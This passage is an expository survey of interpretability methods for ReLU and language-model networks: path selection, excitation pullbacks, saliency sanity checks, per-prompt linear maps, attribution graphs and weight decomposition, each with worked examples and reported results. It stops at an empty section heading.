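Lim and colleagues use "path" to mean a connected set of hidden units. The set can include several units in a layer, so one path can contain several single routes through the network. A path is complete if it has at least one unit in every hidden layer, and active if all its units are on. The linear model of a complete path adds up the weights of all the single routes in the path, along with the contributions of the first layer's biases. It doesn't include biases in later layers, so the table lists them separately.

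The selection algorithm works backwards from a target class:

1. In the last hidden layer, compute how much each unit contributes to the score of every class.
2. Convert each unit's contributions into shares that add up to 1, using softmax, which raises e to the power of each contribution and divides by the total. The unit's importance is the target class's share.
3. Keep the units with the highest importance, up to a maximum number called the width. Drop any unit whose importance is not above 1 divided by the number of classes.
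4. Repeat this in the layer below, counting only contributions that pass through the units already kept. Stop after a chosen number of layers, called the depth.

If the depth does not reach the first layer, the method uses the ordinary gradient for the remaining layers, which includes every active path through them. The attribution map is the resulting coefficients multiplied by the input.

In the example, the target is the positive class, the depth is 2 and the width is 1. The algorithm keeps k, which has an importance of 0.98. In the first layer, it keeps h1, which has an importance of 0.95, and drops h2, which has 0.27. It would drop h2 at any width because 0.27 is below the threshold, which is 0.5 for two classes. Contribution-based pathways could include h2 because they rank units by the size of their effect, regardless of sign.

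A unit's importance also depends on the other classes. Suppose a unit in a ten-class network adds 10 to the target's score, 13 to a rival's and nothing to the rest. Its importance is about 0.05, below the threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm drops it even though it greatly raises the target's score. The algorithm therefore selects units that favour the target over its rivals, a narrower set than the units that produced the target's score.

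### Insertion and deletion

Lim and colleagues tested their maps with two standard measures, insertion and deletion. Insertion measures the network's confidence in the class as pixels are restored to a blank image, starting with those that have the highest attribution scores. Deletion measures it as pixels are removed from the full image in the same order. Each score is the area under the confidence curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. A good map ranks the most important pixels first, so confidence should rise quickly during insertion, giving a high score, and fall quickly during deletion, giving a low one.

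The main experiment used VGG-16 and ten classes from ImageNet. A second experiment used ResNet-18 on the same classes, and a third used a small network with five layers of weights on CIFAR-10. In the table, "Ins." means insertion and "Del." means deletion.

| Method | VGG-16 Ins. | VGG-16 Del. | ResNet-18 Ins. | ResNet-18 Del. | CIFAR-10 Ins. | CIFAR-10 Del. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.822 | 0.255 | 0.580 | 0.210 | 0.518 | 0.198 |
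| Gradient times input | 0.883 | 0.215 | 0.689 | 0.180 | 0.742 | 0.142 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 | 0.713 | 0.172 | 0.790 | 0.148 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.924 | 0.168 | 0.704 | 0.181 | 0.772 | 0.163 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.920 | 0.275 | 0.732 | 0.225 | 0.677 | 0.386 |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.928 | 0.438 | 0.762 | 0.246 | 0.683 | 0.396 |
| Chosen paths | 0.936 | 0.179 | 0.805 | 0.179 | 0.833 | 0.239 |

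The methods in the first two rows are equivalent to unwrapping. On VGG-16, choosing paths did better than either of them on both insertion and deletion. It had the best insertion score of all the methods, only 0.008 ahead of Guided GradCAM, and came third on deletion. On CIFAR-10, it again had the best insertion score but came fifth of seven on deletion, well behind gradient times input.

A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other if an image contains more evidence than the network needs. If the network can recognize a fox from its eyes alone or its ears alone, a map that highlights only the eyes will do well on insertion, because restoring them brings back the prediction. It will do badly on deletion, because the ears still support the prediction after the eyes are gone. A method that leaves paths out may be more prone to this than one that keeps them all. Lim and colleagues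 explain the CIFAR-10 result differently, saying that objects fill most of these tiny images, so the surrounding pixels can still influence the prediction.

The insertion test also favours the method because the algorithm keeps units that raise the target class above the other classes, and insertion measures how quickly the network's confidence in the target class rises. The full gradient of the class score does not compare classes. A useful control would subtract the average gradient of the other classes from the target's gradient, without selecting any paths. If the resulting map scored as well as the method's, the improvement would come from comparing classes rather than from choosing paths.

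The maps also depend on how many layers the selection covers and how many units it keeps in each. When it covered only the top layers, a few units per layer were enough and adding more made the maps worse. When it covered all 15 hidden layers of VGG-16, keeping more units could improve them. Lim and colleagues do not state which setting produced the scores in their comparison. If they chose the setting that scored best on the same images, the small lead on VGG-16 would be weak evidence that the method is better. Ten classes are also too few to show how the threshold works with 1,000, where the minimum importance falls from 0.1 to 0.001.

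### The fox and the mantis

The method can also give several explanations for one prediction. For a picture of a fox, the algorithm kept more than one unit in the last hidden layer, and Lim and colleagues built a separate path down from each. The map for one path highlighted the fox's eyes, and the map for another highlighted its ear. In a picture of two huskies, the maps for different paths highlighted different dogs. The full gradient gives a single map for the class, so it cannot separate these parts.

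The network misclassified another picture, of a mantis, as a prison, with "mantis" as its second choice. Lim and colleagues ran the algorithm once for each of these two classes. The "mantis" map marked one part of the image, while the "prison" map marked the background, which they say looks like prison bars. They conclude that the method can identify what causes a misclassification.

The map for the mantis picture suggests a cause for the prediction, but the paper does not test it by changing the picture. Replacing the background and running the network again would show whether the bars were responsible. The algorithm also usually finds something for whichever target class it is given, so a plausible "prison" map is weak evidence by itself.

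An appendix shows that, within each class, the algorithm selected some units for nearly every image and others almost never. The frequently selected units differed even between similar classes such as huskies and red foxes. Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that each class has its own path. But some of this regularity follows from the selection rule, because a unit's weights into the class scores are the same for every image.

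### Consistency at the cost of completeness

In the small network, dropping the opposing path gives the wrong coefficient for x2. At (1, 4), the part through h1 contributes 3, which equals the output because the other parts cancel. At (1, 3.5), the output is still 3, but the part through h1 contributes only 2.5. An explanation that keeps only this part gives x2 a coefficient of +1. Unwrapping correctly gives 0, since a small change in x2 at (1, 4) does not change the output.

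The coefficient of +1 becomes correct once x2 falls below 3, because h2 switches off and the output then falls with x2, reaching 2 at (1, 2). If x2 rises, the output stays at 3. So the chosen part describes how the output responds to a large decrease in x2, while the full map describes how it responds to changes close to the input.

As x2 rises past 3 with x1 at 1, the coefficients of the full map jump from (−1, 1) to (−2, 0), while those of the chosen part, through h1, stay at (−1, 1). The chosen part therefore gives two similar inputs on either side of that boundary the same explanation, which could also help people compare predictions.

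But the selection rule can also remove every complete path. At (3, 1.5), h1 is off, h2 = 0.5 and y = 0.5, so the network predicts the positive class. The only active unit in the first layer counts against that class, so the rule drops it and no complete path remains. The prediction is positive only because of the bias of 2 at k. The full linear map includes this bias in its constant term, but an explanation restricted to supporting paths cannot include it.

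Consistency and completeness conflict only if one set of coefficients has to provide both. An explanation that listed the supporting part (3), the opposing part (−1) and the remaining biases (1) would separate the evidence and still add up to the output. The two maps for the mantis are close to such a list, but they do not add up to either class's score because they cover only the units that the algorithm selected for each class.

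## Softening the gates in the backward pass

Lim and colleagues either keep a unit or drop it. A gentler option is to keep every path and weight it by how strongly its units are on. An ordinary gate is 1 whether the pre-activation is 0.01 or 10, and 0 at −0.01. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Pulling back the curtain on ReLU networks*, attributes the noise in gradient maps to these hard gates. On this view, the active subnetwork is the right thing to study, but it includes units that are barely on and leaves out units that are barely off.

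In the example network, the inputs (1.55, 1) and (1.45, 1) give v2 pre-activations of 0.1 and −0.1. The outputs are almost the same, 3.9 and 4.0, but the coefficients are (−2, 7) for the first input and (0, 4) for the second. The difference, (−2, 3), is v2's whole contribution to the coefficients. As at any gate flip, v2's contribution to the output is zero at the boundary, so the coefficients can jump while the output does not. Satkiewicz argues that ordinary training does little to keep such differences small, because they hardly affect the output.

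### Excitation pullbacks and the implicit linear model

The remedy, first posted in July 2025, leaves the forward pass alone, so the network makes its usual prediction. On the way back, each ReLU multiplies the signal by a soft gate between 0 and 1:

soft gate = 1/(1 + e^(−z/0.3)), where z is the unit's pre-activation

The resulting map is the excitation pullback. Each path is weighted by the product of its soft gates. A path through ten strongly active units keeps almost its full weight, while one through ten units near zero keeps about a thousandth of it. The 0.3 is a temperature. Lowering it towards 0 brings back the ordinary gradient, and raising it without limit moves every gate towards 1/2, so every image gets the same map. Satkiewicz found that values from about 0.15 to 0.5 worked well.

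On ResNet50, VGG11 and DenseNet121 trained on ImageNet, the plain gradients looked like noise, while the excitation pullbacks showed recognizable features that changed with the target class. The evidence was only visual and came from pictures of five classes, including churches, golf balls and garbage trucks.

Satkiewicz suggests that the pictures are clear because the network contains a model that is more regular than its gradients show. According to the "path stability hypothesis", each training image acquires a core set of paths early in training. The image's active paths then vary around this set, but the output of the core paths alone stays correlated with the network's output. The soft gates of the trained network roughly pick out the same paths. If all this is true, most of training adjusts the weights of a linear model with fixed path features, and the excitation pullback approximates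 that model's gradient.

This claim is about path features, not pixels. In a forum discussion of the work, *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable*, a reader objected that linear models cannot do what deep networks do. Satkiewicz replied that "linear" meant linear after a fixed transformation of the input, as in a kernel machine.

Satkiewicz expects the hypothesis to hold only partially and did not measure path stability. Srivastava and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of gates switch per pass after the first few passes, which gives the hypothesis some support. But paths are much less stable than gates. If each gate independently had a 5% chance of switching, a path through 50 active units would stay open only 8% of the time. The implicit model can also be tested directly by multiplying each class's excitation pullback by the image and checking whether the class the network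 chose gets the highest score. Satkiewicz concedes that this may change the prediction but does not report how often it does.

The revised paper by Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń keeps the soft gates, the view that hard gates hide useful structure, and the idea that strongly active paths carry an important part of the computation. It moves the stability hypothesis to an appendix as a conjecture for future work and now bases its main argument on measurements. It also extends the method to transformers, which requires a distinction that ReLU networks don't need.

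### When a pullback is not a gradient

A pullback carries an output direction back through the network, treating each layer as the linear map selected by the input. The gradient also includes the input's effect on which maps are selected. In a ReLU network the two are equal, because a small change to the input doesn't switch a gate on or off unless the gate is at its boundary.

SiLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU that multiplies z by the gate σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The pullback holds this gate fixed and multiplies by it. The gradient multiplies by the slope of the whole function:

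slope of SiLU = σ(z) + z · σ(z) · (1 − σ(z))

At z = −2, the gate is 0.12 and the slope is −0.09, so the pullback and the gradient have opposite signs. The pullback describes how the unit's output was computed, so multiplying the gate by z recovers that output, −2 · 0.12 = −0.24. Multiplying the slope by z gives +0.18 instead, because the gradient describes how the output would change.

The gradient and the pullback differ more for layer normalization, which transformers use. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The numbers 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become 1 and −1. Changing the 3 to 3.1 still gives 1 and −1, so the gradient is zero. The pullback holds the mean and standard deviation fixed, so the signal passes through.

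For attention, Satkiewicz and colleagues hold fixed the weights that determine how much each image patch takes from the others, so the signal flows back only through the values being combined. This makes the operation linear but leaves out how the image determined the attention weights, just as a list of active paths leaves out why the gates are open.

### A soft gate as an average hard gate

The revised paper also gives a reason for the shape of the soft gate. Suppose we add random noise to a unit's pre-activation before checking its sign. The noise has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Because the noisy gate is always 0 or 1, its average is the probability that it is open:

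soft gate = P(z + noise > 0) = Φ(z/τ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The curve is very similar to the earlier one, and τ again acts as a temperature. The default τ for ReLU is 0.6, which gives a gate of 0.43 at z = −0.1, 0.57 at z = 0.1 and 0.95 at z = 1.

Softening only v2 in the example network, and leaving the other gates hard, gives these coefficients:

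| Input | Hard gate of v2 | Coefficients | Soft gate of v2 | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.55, 1) | 1 | (−2, 7) | 0.57 | (−1.13, 5.70) |
| (1.45, 1) | 0 | (0, 4) | 0.43 | (−0.87, 5.30) |

The two explanations are now similar, but neither is the linear map the network applied. At (1.55, 1), raising x1 by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.02, while the soft coefficient predicts a drop of 0.011. As x1 rises from 1.45 to 1.55, the output falls by 0.1, an average slope of −1, and both soft coefficients are closer to this slope than the hard ones are. Softening makes the explanation less accurate for the smallest changes but more accurate for somewhat larger ones.

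The method multiplies the soft gates along a path. This product equals the path's average activity only if the noise is independent from unit to unit and doesn't spread to later layers. For example, if two successive units both have pre-activations of zero, each has a soft gate of 0.5 and the product is 0.25. But the path would be open half the time if the same noise moved both units, and never if the noise moved them in opposite directions. A real change to an image moves many units at once, so the argument supports the soft gate of a single unit better than the complete map.

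The soft map also changes when we rescale a unit's weights in a way that leaves the network's function and path weights unchanged. If we multiply v2's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the pre-activation at (1.55, 1) rises from 0.1 to 1, the soft gate rises to 0.95, and the coefficients become (−1.90, 6.86). The ordinary gradient does not change. In principle each unit should have its own temperature, but batch normalization reduces the problem by putting pre-activations on similar scales, and Satkiewicz credits it for the success of a single temperature. Satkiewicz found it harder to get clear pictures from a newer set of ResNet50 weights, and suspects that their pre-activations are distributed differently.

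### Pullback ascent

A single map shows which pixel changes should raise a class score. Pullback ascent makes those changes and repeats the process:

1. Compute the soft pullback for the chosen class and scale it to length 1.
2. Add α times this direction to the image, and keep the pixel values within their valid range.
3. Run the network on the new image and return to step 1, for K steps in total.

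The explanation is the final image minus the original. The defaults are α = 20 and K = 5. Each step recomputes the pre-activations, so a unit that was almost active at the start can become strongly active and contribute more to the next step.

If the target is the correct class, the changes tend to strengthen features that are already visible, and if it is another class, they show which features the image would need for the network to predict that class. In one picture, ascent towards "church" turned a boy's nose into a steeple. The steeple suggests what raises the "church" score, but it doesn't explain the network's original prediction for the picture. Ordinary gradient ascent usually produces changes that look more like noise unless researchers add strong constraints.

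### Tests on 1,000 images

Satkiewicz and colleagues compared pullbacks with gradients on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, using ResNet50, VGG11 and PVT, a small vision transformer. They used five main measures:

- Infidelity replaces patches of the image, uses the map to predict the change in the class score, and averages the squared error of the prediction.
- Focus measures how well the map locates the target class.
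- Faithfulness correlation measures whether groups of pixels with higher total scores cause larger drops when they are altered.
- Monotonicity correlation measures whether altering higher-scoring pixels changes the output more, in either direction.
- Max sensitivity is the largest relative change in the map when the image changes slightly.

The table compares a single soft pullback with the plain gradient. The gradient scores are calculated from the pullback scores and the mean differences between the two methods. Lower is better for infidelity and max sensitivity, and higher is better for the other metrics.

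| Measure | ResNet50, gradient | ResNet50, soft | VGG11, gradient | VGG11, soft | PVT, gradient | PVT, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 83.3 | 6.0 | 100.1 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Focus | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Max sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.03 | 1.07 |

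On the two ReLU networks, the soft pullback was clearly better on every measure. The improvement in max sensitivity is almost guaranteed, since soft gates change continuously with the input. The improvements in infidelity and faithfulness correlation are more informative because those tests alter the image and run the original network with its hard gates.

Pullback ascent also did better than gradient ascent, cutting infidelity by a factor of 5.5 on ResNet50, 3.3 on VGG11 and 2.8 on PVT. But faithfulness correlation on PVT stayed at 0.12, so a map can have a much smaller squared error without being noticeably better at identifying which groups of pixels matter more.

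Two further tests used soft pullbacks inside existing averaging methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and FusionGrad also adds noise to the weights. Four pairs of methods, three networks and five measures gave 60 comparisons. Pullbacks did better in 46 and worse in seven, and in the other seven the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Some kind of pullback had the best mean score in 13 of the 15 combinations of network and measure.

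Softening failed mainly when both methods averaged over noise. There it improved only one of the 12 comparisons that used a correlation, and made five worse. Without averaging, it improved ten of 12. Soft gates therefore seem to bring much of the same benefit as averaging over noise, and combining the two helps little with identifying the important pixels. Adding soft gates to averaging still improved infidelity, focus and max sensitivity. Soft gates are also much faster than averaging. For ten images on ResNet50, a soft pullback took 0.10 seconds, compared with 0.06 for a gradient and 2.63 for SmoothGrad.

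The PVT results provide little evidence about softening. PVT uses GELU, whose gate is Φ(z), and the method replaces this with Φ(z/τ). The default τ for PVT is 1, which leaves the gate unchanged, and the attention weights are also unchanged. The improvements on PVT must therefore come from using a pullback instead of a gradient. When Satkiewicz and colleagues softened the GELU gates by raising τ to 2, all five measures got worse. Sharpening the gates by lowering τ to 0.5 improved every measure except infidelity for the single pullback.

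Temperature also mattered on ResNet50, where infidelity was 25.5 at τ = 0.3, 6.0 at the default of 0.6 and 6.6 at 1. All three are far below the gradient's 83.3, so the advantage doesn't depend on one well-chosen setting.

### The warning from guided backpropagation

The clear pictures from guided backpropagation, which also changes only the backward pass, have misled researchers before. Besides blocking the signal at closed gates, this method sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU. The resulting maps follow the outlines of objects.

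For a = (2, 1) in the example network, the backward signal is 2 at v1 and −1 at v2. Guided backpropagation replaces the −1 with 0, which gives 2 at u1, 2 at u2 and −2 at u3. It then replaces the −2 with 0 and ends with the map (2, 2), while the gradient is (−2, 7). If we change the weight from v2 to the output from −1 to −100, the gradient becomes (−200, 304) and the output drops from 3 to −96, but the guided map is still (2, 2).

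Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found the same insensitivity in large networks. When they replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, the gradient's maps changed but guided backpropagation's barely did. An edge detector, which has no trained weights, produced very similar pictures. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls guided backpropagation essentially an edge detector.

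Adebayo and colleagues also found that judging the maps by eye is a poor test. With gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomized several blocks of the network, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original map. The outline came from the input image. A soft pullback is not multiplied by the image, but its gates are computed from it, and the gates of an untrained convolutional network could also trace edges.

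Satkiewicz and colleagues report no weight-randomization test for soft pullbacks. This is a serious gap because the method's appeal began with its pictures, and the test would take little compute. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all the methods that left the backward pass unmodified were sensitive to randomized weights, but that result doesn't cover soft pullbacks, which modify the backward pass.

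Soft-gated maps would probably not fail the test as badly as guided backpropagation, because soft gates shrink a negative signal without deleting it. The change from −1 to −100 would therefore show up in the map. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the test's result, and reports custom tasks on which guided backpropagation and the plain gradient do equally well. Passing the test would still show that the clear features depend on what the network learned.

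The closest test Satkiewicz and colleagues ran compares two maps of the same image, one for the correct class and one for a random other class. A method that only traces edges would give nearly identical maps. In an earlier draft, with 500 images and VGG11, the average correlation between the two maps was 0.998 for deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, and −0.05 for soft pullbacks. This is good evidence that soft pullbacks respond to the class.

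However, an average near zero can result from strong correlations of opposite sign cancelling out. In the revised paper's results for ResNet50, the average has a magnitude of 0.06 but the standard deviation is 0.42, so the maps for two classes often resemble each other or each other's negatives. Pullback ascent had higher averages, between 0.12 and 0.21, and less spread. For single soft pullbacks on ResNet50, the standard deviation grew from 0.26 to 0.45 as τ rose from 0.3 to 1, while the average stayed near zero. Softer gates thus made the maps steadier, but also made the maps for two classes more alike, apart from sign.

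## The same idea in language models

The soft gates in the previous section existed only in the backward pass. Most current language models also have soft gates in the forward pass, because their units use smooth functions such as SiLU and GELU. No range of inputs turns such a unit fully off, so these models have no linear regions, and the active subnetwork is the whole network. Language models also contain attention and normalization, which have no on/off gates.

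A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a list of numbers called its embedding. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feedforward networks, called MLPs, process each token separately, and the gates are in these MLPs.

### Soft gates that are still exact

Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating*, build the common activation functions from one adjustable gate:

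gate(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−k·z))

With k = 1, the product of z and the gate is exactly SiLU. As k grows, the gate approaches a hard switch and the product approaches ReLU. With k = 1.702, the product matches GELU, whose exact gate is Φ(z), to within 0.3%.

| Pre-activation | ReLU gate | SiLU gate | GELU gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
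| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A path through three SiLU units with pre-activations of 2, 2 and −2 keeps 0.88 · 0.88 · 0.12, or about 9%, of its weight. In a ReLU network it would keep none. A sign code, which records only the signs of the pre-activations, still gives a list of on and off units, but that list no longer determines the linear map.

Llama models use a variant called SwiGLU, in which each unit has two weight vectors:

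SwiGLU(x) = SiLU(u · x) · (w · x)

This is similar to the GaLU but smooth, with u controlling the gate and w the linear part. Gradient descent can train u here, which it could not do with the GaLU's hard gate. The factor that multiplies w · x can also exceed 1; for example, it is 4.97 when u · x = 5.

### A linear map for one prompt

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) turns whole language models into linear maps, a separate one for each prompt. The method runs the model normally, then freezes the gates, normalization divisors and attention weights at their values for that prompt, much as the pullbacks for image transformers do. In SwiGLU, it freezes the whole factor SiLU(u · x).

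Only weighted sums remain, and they multiply together just as the weight and gate matrices of a ReLU network did. The result is one matrix J per token:

y = J0 · x0 + J1 · x1 + … + Jk · xk

The x's are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, and y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Golden computes the matrices with a backward pass that treats the fixed quantities as constants, so the matrices are a pullback rather than a gradient. The formula has no constant term because the models' linear layers have no biases. In Llama 3.2 3B, an embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each token's matrix has more than nine million coefficients. Computing the matrices for eight tokens took about ten seconds.

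Golden's main example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". For Qwen 3 14B, the linear map reproduced y with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, while the ordinary gradient did not come close to reproducing it. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, used less precise arithmetic and had errors of about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. Because the errors shrink as the arithmetic becomes more precise, they are rounding errors. The match confirms that the method froze the right quantities, but it would be just as close for a model with random weights.

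The matrices themselves gave more informative results. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its singular value. Golden translated the strongest directions back into tokens. For Llama 3.2 3B, which continued the prompt with "most", the output directions included "most" and "first". The input directions included "bridge" and "Marin", along with tokens with no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, the directions were unintelligible at early layers, but words about bridges and roads became clear by layer 25.

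A few pieces were much stronger than the rest. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. Golden concludes that a few directions can approximate the entire computation, but the stable rank alone doesn't show this, because the output also depends on how well the embedding lines up with each direction. For example, singular values of 10 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.01, but an embedding with components of 1 and 20 along the two input directions produces outputs of 10 and 20, so the weaker piece contributes more. Deleting the weak pieces and checking whether the prediction stays the same would test Golden's conclusion directly.

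The map is valid for one prompt only. A ReLU network keeps the same map throughout a linear region, but Golden reports that the language model's map is already extremely different a short distance from the original embeddings. Golden considers this less of a problem for language models because real prompts contain only whole tokens, never the points between them. But replacing one word also changes the gates and attention weights, which changes the matrix for every later token. The term for "bridge" is therefore not the effect of deleting "bridge" from the prompt.

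Golden tested one map outside its own prompt, taking it from an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixing its output into the model's processing of other text. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Gemma 3 12B invented a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden takes this as validation that the maps capture meaning, but the three published examples support little more than the claim that the map carries some of the phrase's content into new text.

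### Replacing soft gates with sparse features

Millions of coefficients are no easier to read than a network, and single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) therefore replaced the units before tracing paths. They trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units they call features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. It has a hard gate that passes on its pre-activation above a threshold and outputs zero below it.

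Training rewards the features for reproducing the MLPs' outputs and penalizes them for being active. In an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which 88 were active for an average token. Used in place of the MLPs, it gave the same top prediction as the original model on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the model got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence.)

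To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term wherever the features fail to match an MLP's output. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalization divisors. The corrected model then produces exactly the original output, and the features that are active affect one another linearly. An attribution graph shows these effects as edges:

edge from s to t = activation of s × total weight of the linear routes from s to t

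A feature with an activation of 2 and a connecting weight of 1.5 adds 3 to the next feature's pre-activation. This is the same path sum, with features in place of ReLU units. The error terms resemble biases because they also start paths partway through the network, but they vary from prompt to prompt and the graph does not explain them.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide by the total entering the same node, so edges of 3 and −1 become shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The strength of a path is the product of its shares. If A is the matrix of shares, the influence of each node on every other, over all paths, is:

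B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. One matrix inversion thus adds up all the paths without listing them. Nodes with little influence on the output are dropped, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes. Because the shares ignore signs, a node whose positive and negative paths cancel still ranks as influential, unlike in the methods that score units by net contribution.

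### From "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

The 18-layer model completes one published prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words of the name. Features for "Digital" activate features that promote an acronym with D in the first remaining position. Features for "Analytics" do the same for A in the second position, and features for "Group" do so for G in the third. These letter features activate others that promote "DAG" as a whole. Separate features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there.

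The boxes in this diagram are partly the result of grouping features by hand. For example, Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features that were active on "Digital" because all three had the same role in this prompt. They found no automatic method that could replace this step.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the diagram by reversing the sign of the activations in a group of features in the original model. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Features that promote "DA" weakened when either "Digital" or "Analytics" was reversed, as the diagram predicts. But a feature's activation is never negative in normal operation, so this test has the same problem as flipping the signs of ReLU units. They also chose the range of layers where each intervention had the largest effect on the output, so the test is better evidence for the direction of an effect than for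 its size.

A more demanding check used the prompt "36+59=" with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model. The graph has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

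### How much ends up in error terms

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph its features explain. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than from error terms. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. If features explain 80% of the input at each of two steps, only 0.8 · 0.8 = 64% can be traced through both.

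For a representative prompt, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output started in error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the more usual design, that share was 63%. Pruning leaves out more. For a different acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 in a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 in the default graph, which has 55. The remaining 30% in the default graph came from error terms and pruned nodes.

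The features can also work differently from the MLPs they replace. Across many pairs of features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect that removing one feature had on the other. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected model and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

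### What frozen attention hides

In the "DAG" graph, the word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the model attends to. Neither the graph nor their interventions can show this effect, because both hold the attention weights fixed.

In other prompts, the answer depends mostly on attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to it. The reason is presumably that it followed an earlier "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

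A graph of active features has a similar gap because it omits inactive features, just as a list of active paths omits the units that are off and the reason they are off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognizing a name suppresses them. Researchers can find these suppressed features by comparing prompts about a known and an unknown person, but only if they already suspect the features exist.

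In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released an open library for building these graphs. Other researchers can now use it to look for such cases.

### Splitting the weights instead

Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder has a different form from the network it imitates, so its features are hard to relate to the weights that do the computing. They instead split the weights themselves into matrices, each of which detects one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. For example, the matrix with rows (2, −2) and (1, −1) computes x1 − x2 and outputs the vector (2(x1 − x2), x1 − x2). This output is zero when x1 and x2 are equal, so even without a gate, the input determines whether the matrix has any effect.

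They divided 24 weight matrices of their small language model into 38,912 such parts, and 9,972 of these were still in use after training. A second network learned to predict which parts matter for each token, and it chose 205 on average, or 2.1% of those in use. The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on different selections of parts. Lower loss is better, and the last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

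| Parts kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

A small selection therefore keeps most of the model's ability to predict text, but it loses the refinements of later training. The selections also failed when an adversary had more steps to choose how strongly to restore the unimportant parts. With 160 steps instead of 20, the divergence from the original predictions rose from 0.83 to 25.3.

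The method also covers attention. A model computes how much one token attends to another by comparing a "query" computed from the first with a "key" computed from the second. The method splits the query and key weight matrices into sums of parts, so the comparison becomes a sum over pairs of parts, one from each matrix. In the second of the model's four layers, one pair directed attention to the most recent tokens across several attention heads, the units into which researchers usually divide attention. Removing the query half of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query part changed it little. Attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out this kind of mechanism.

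Splitting the weights also affects what it means for two inputs to share a path. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features, so the measured overlap between two prompts depends partly on how many features the researchers trained. Bushnaq and colleagues found the same tendency in their own transcoders, which used nearly all their features at both sizes tested. But the number of weight parts in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as capacity varied from half to four times the original, on a slightly different count from the one above. The parts also gave better predictions than transcoders for the same number of active elements, but that advantage disappeared when both methods used the same training objective.

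### Overlap between maths, questions and stories

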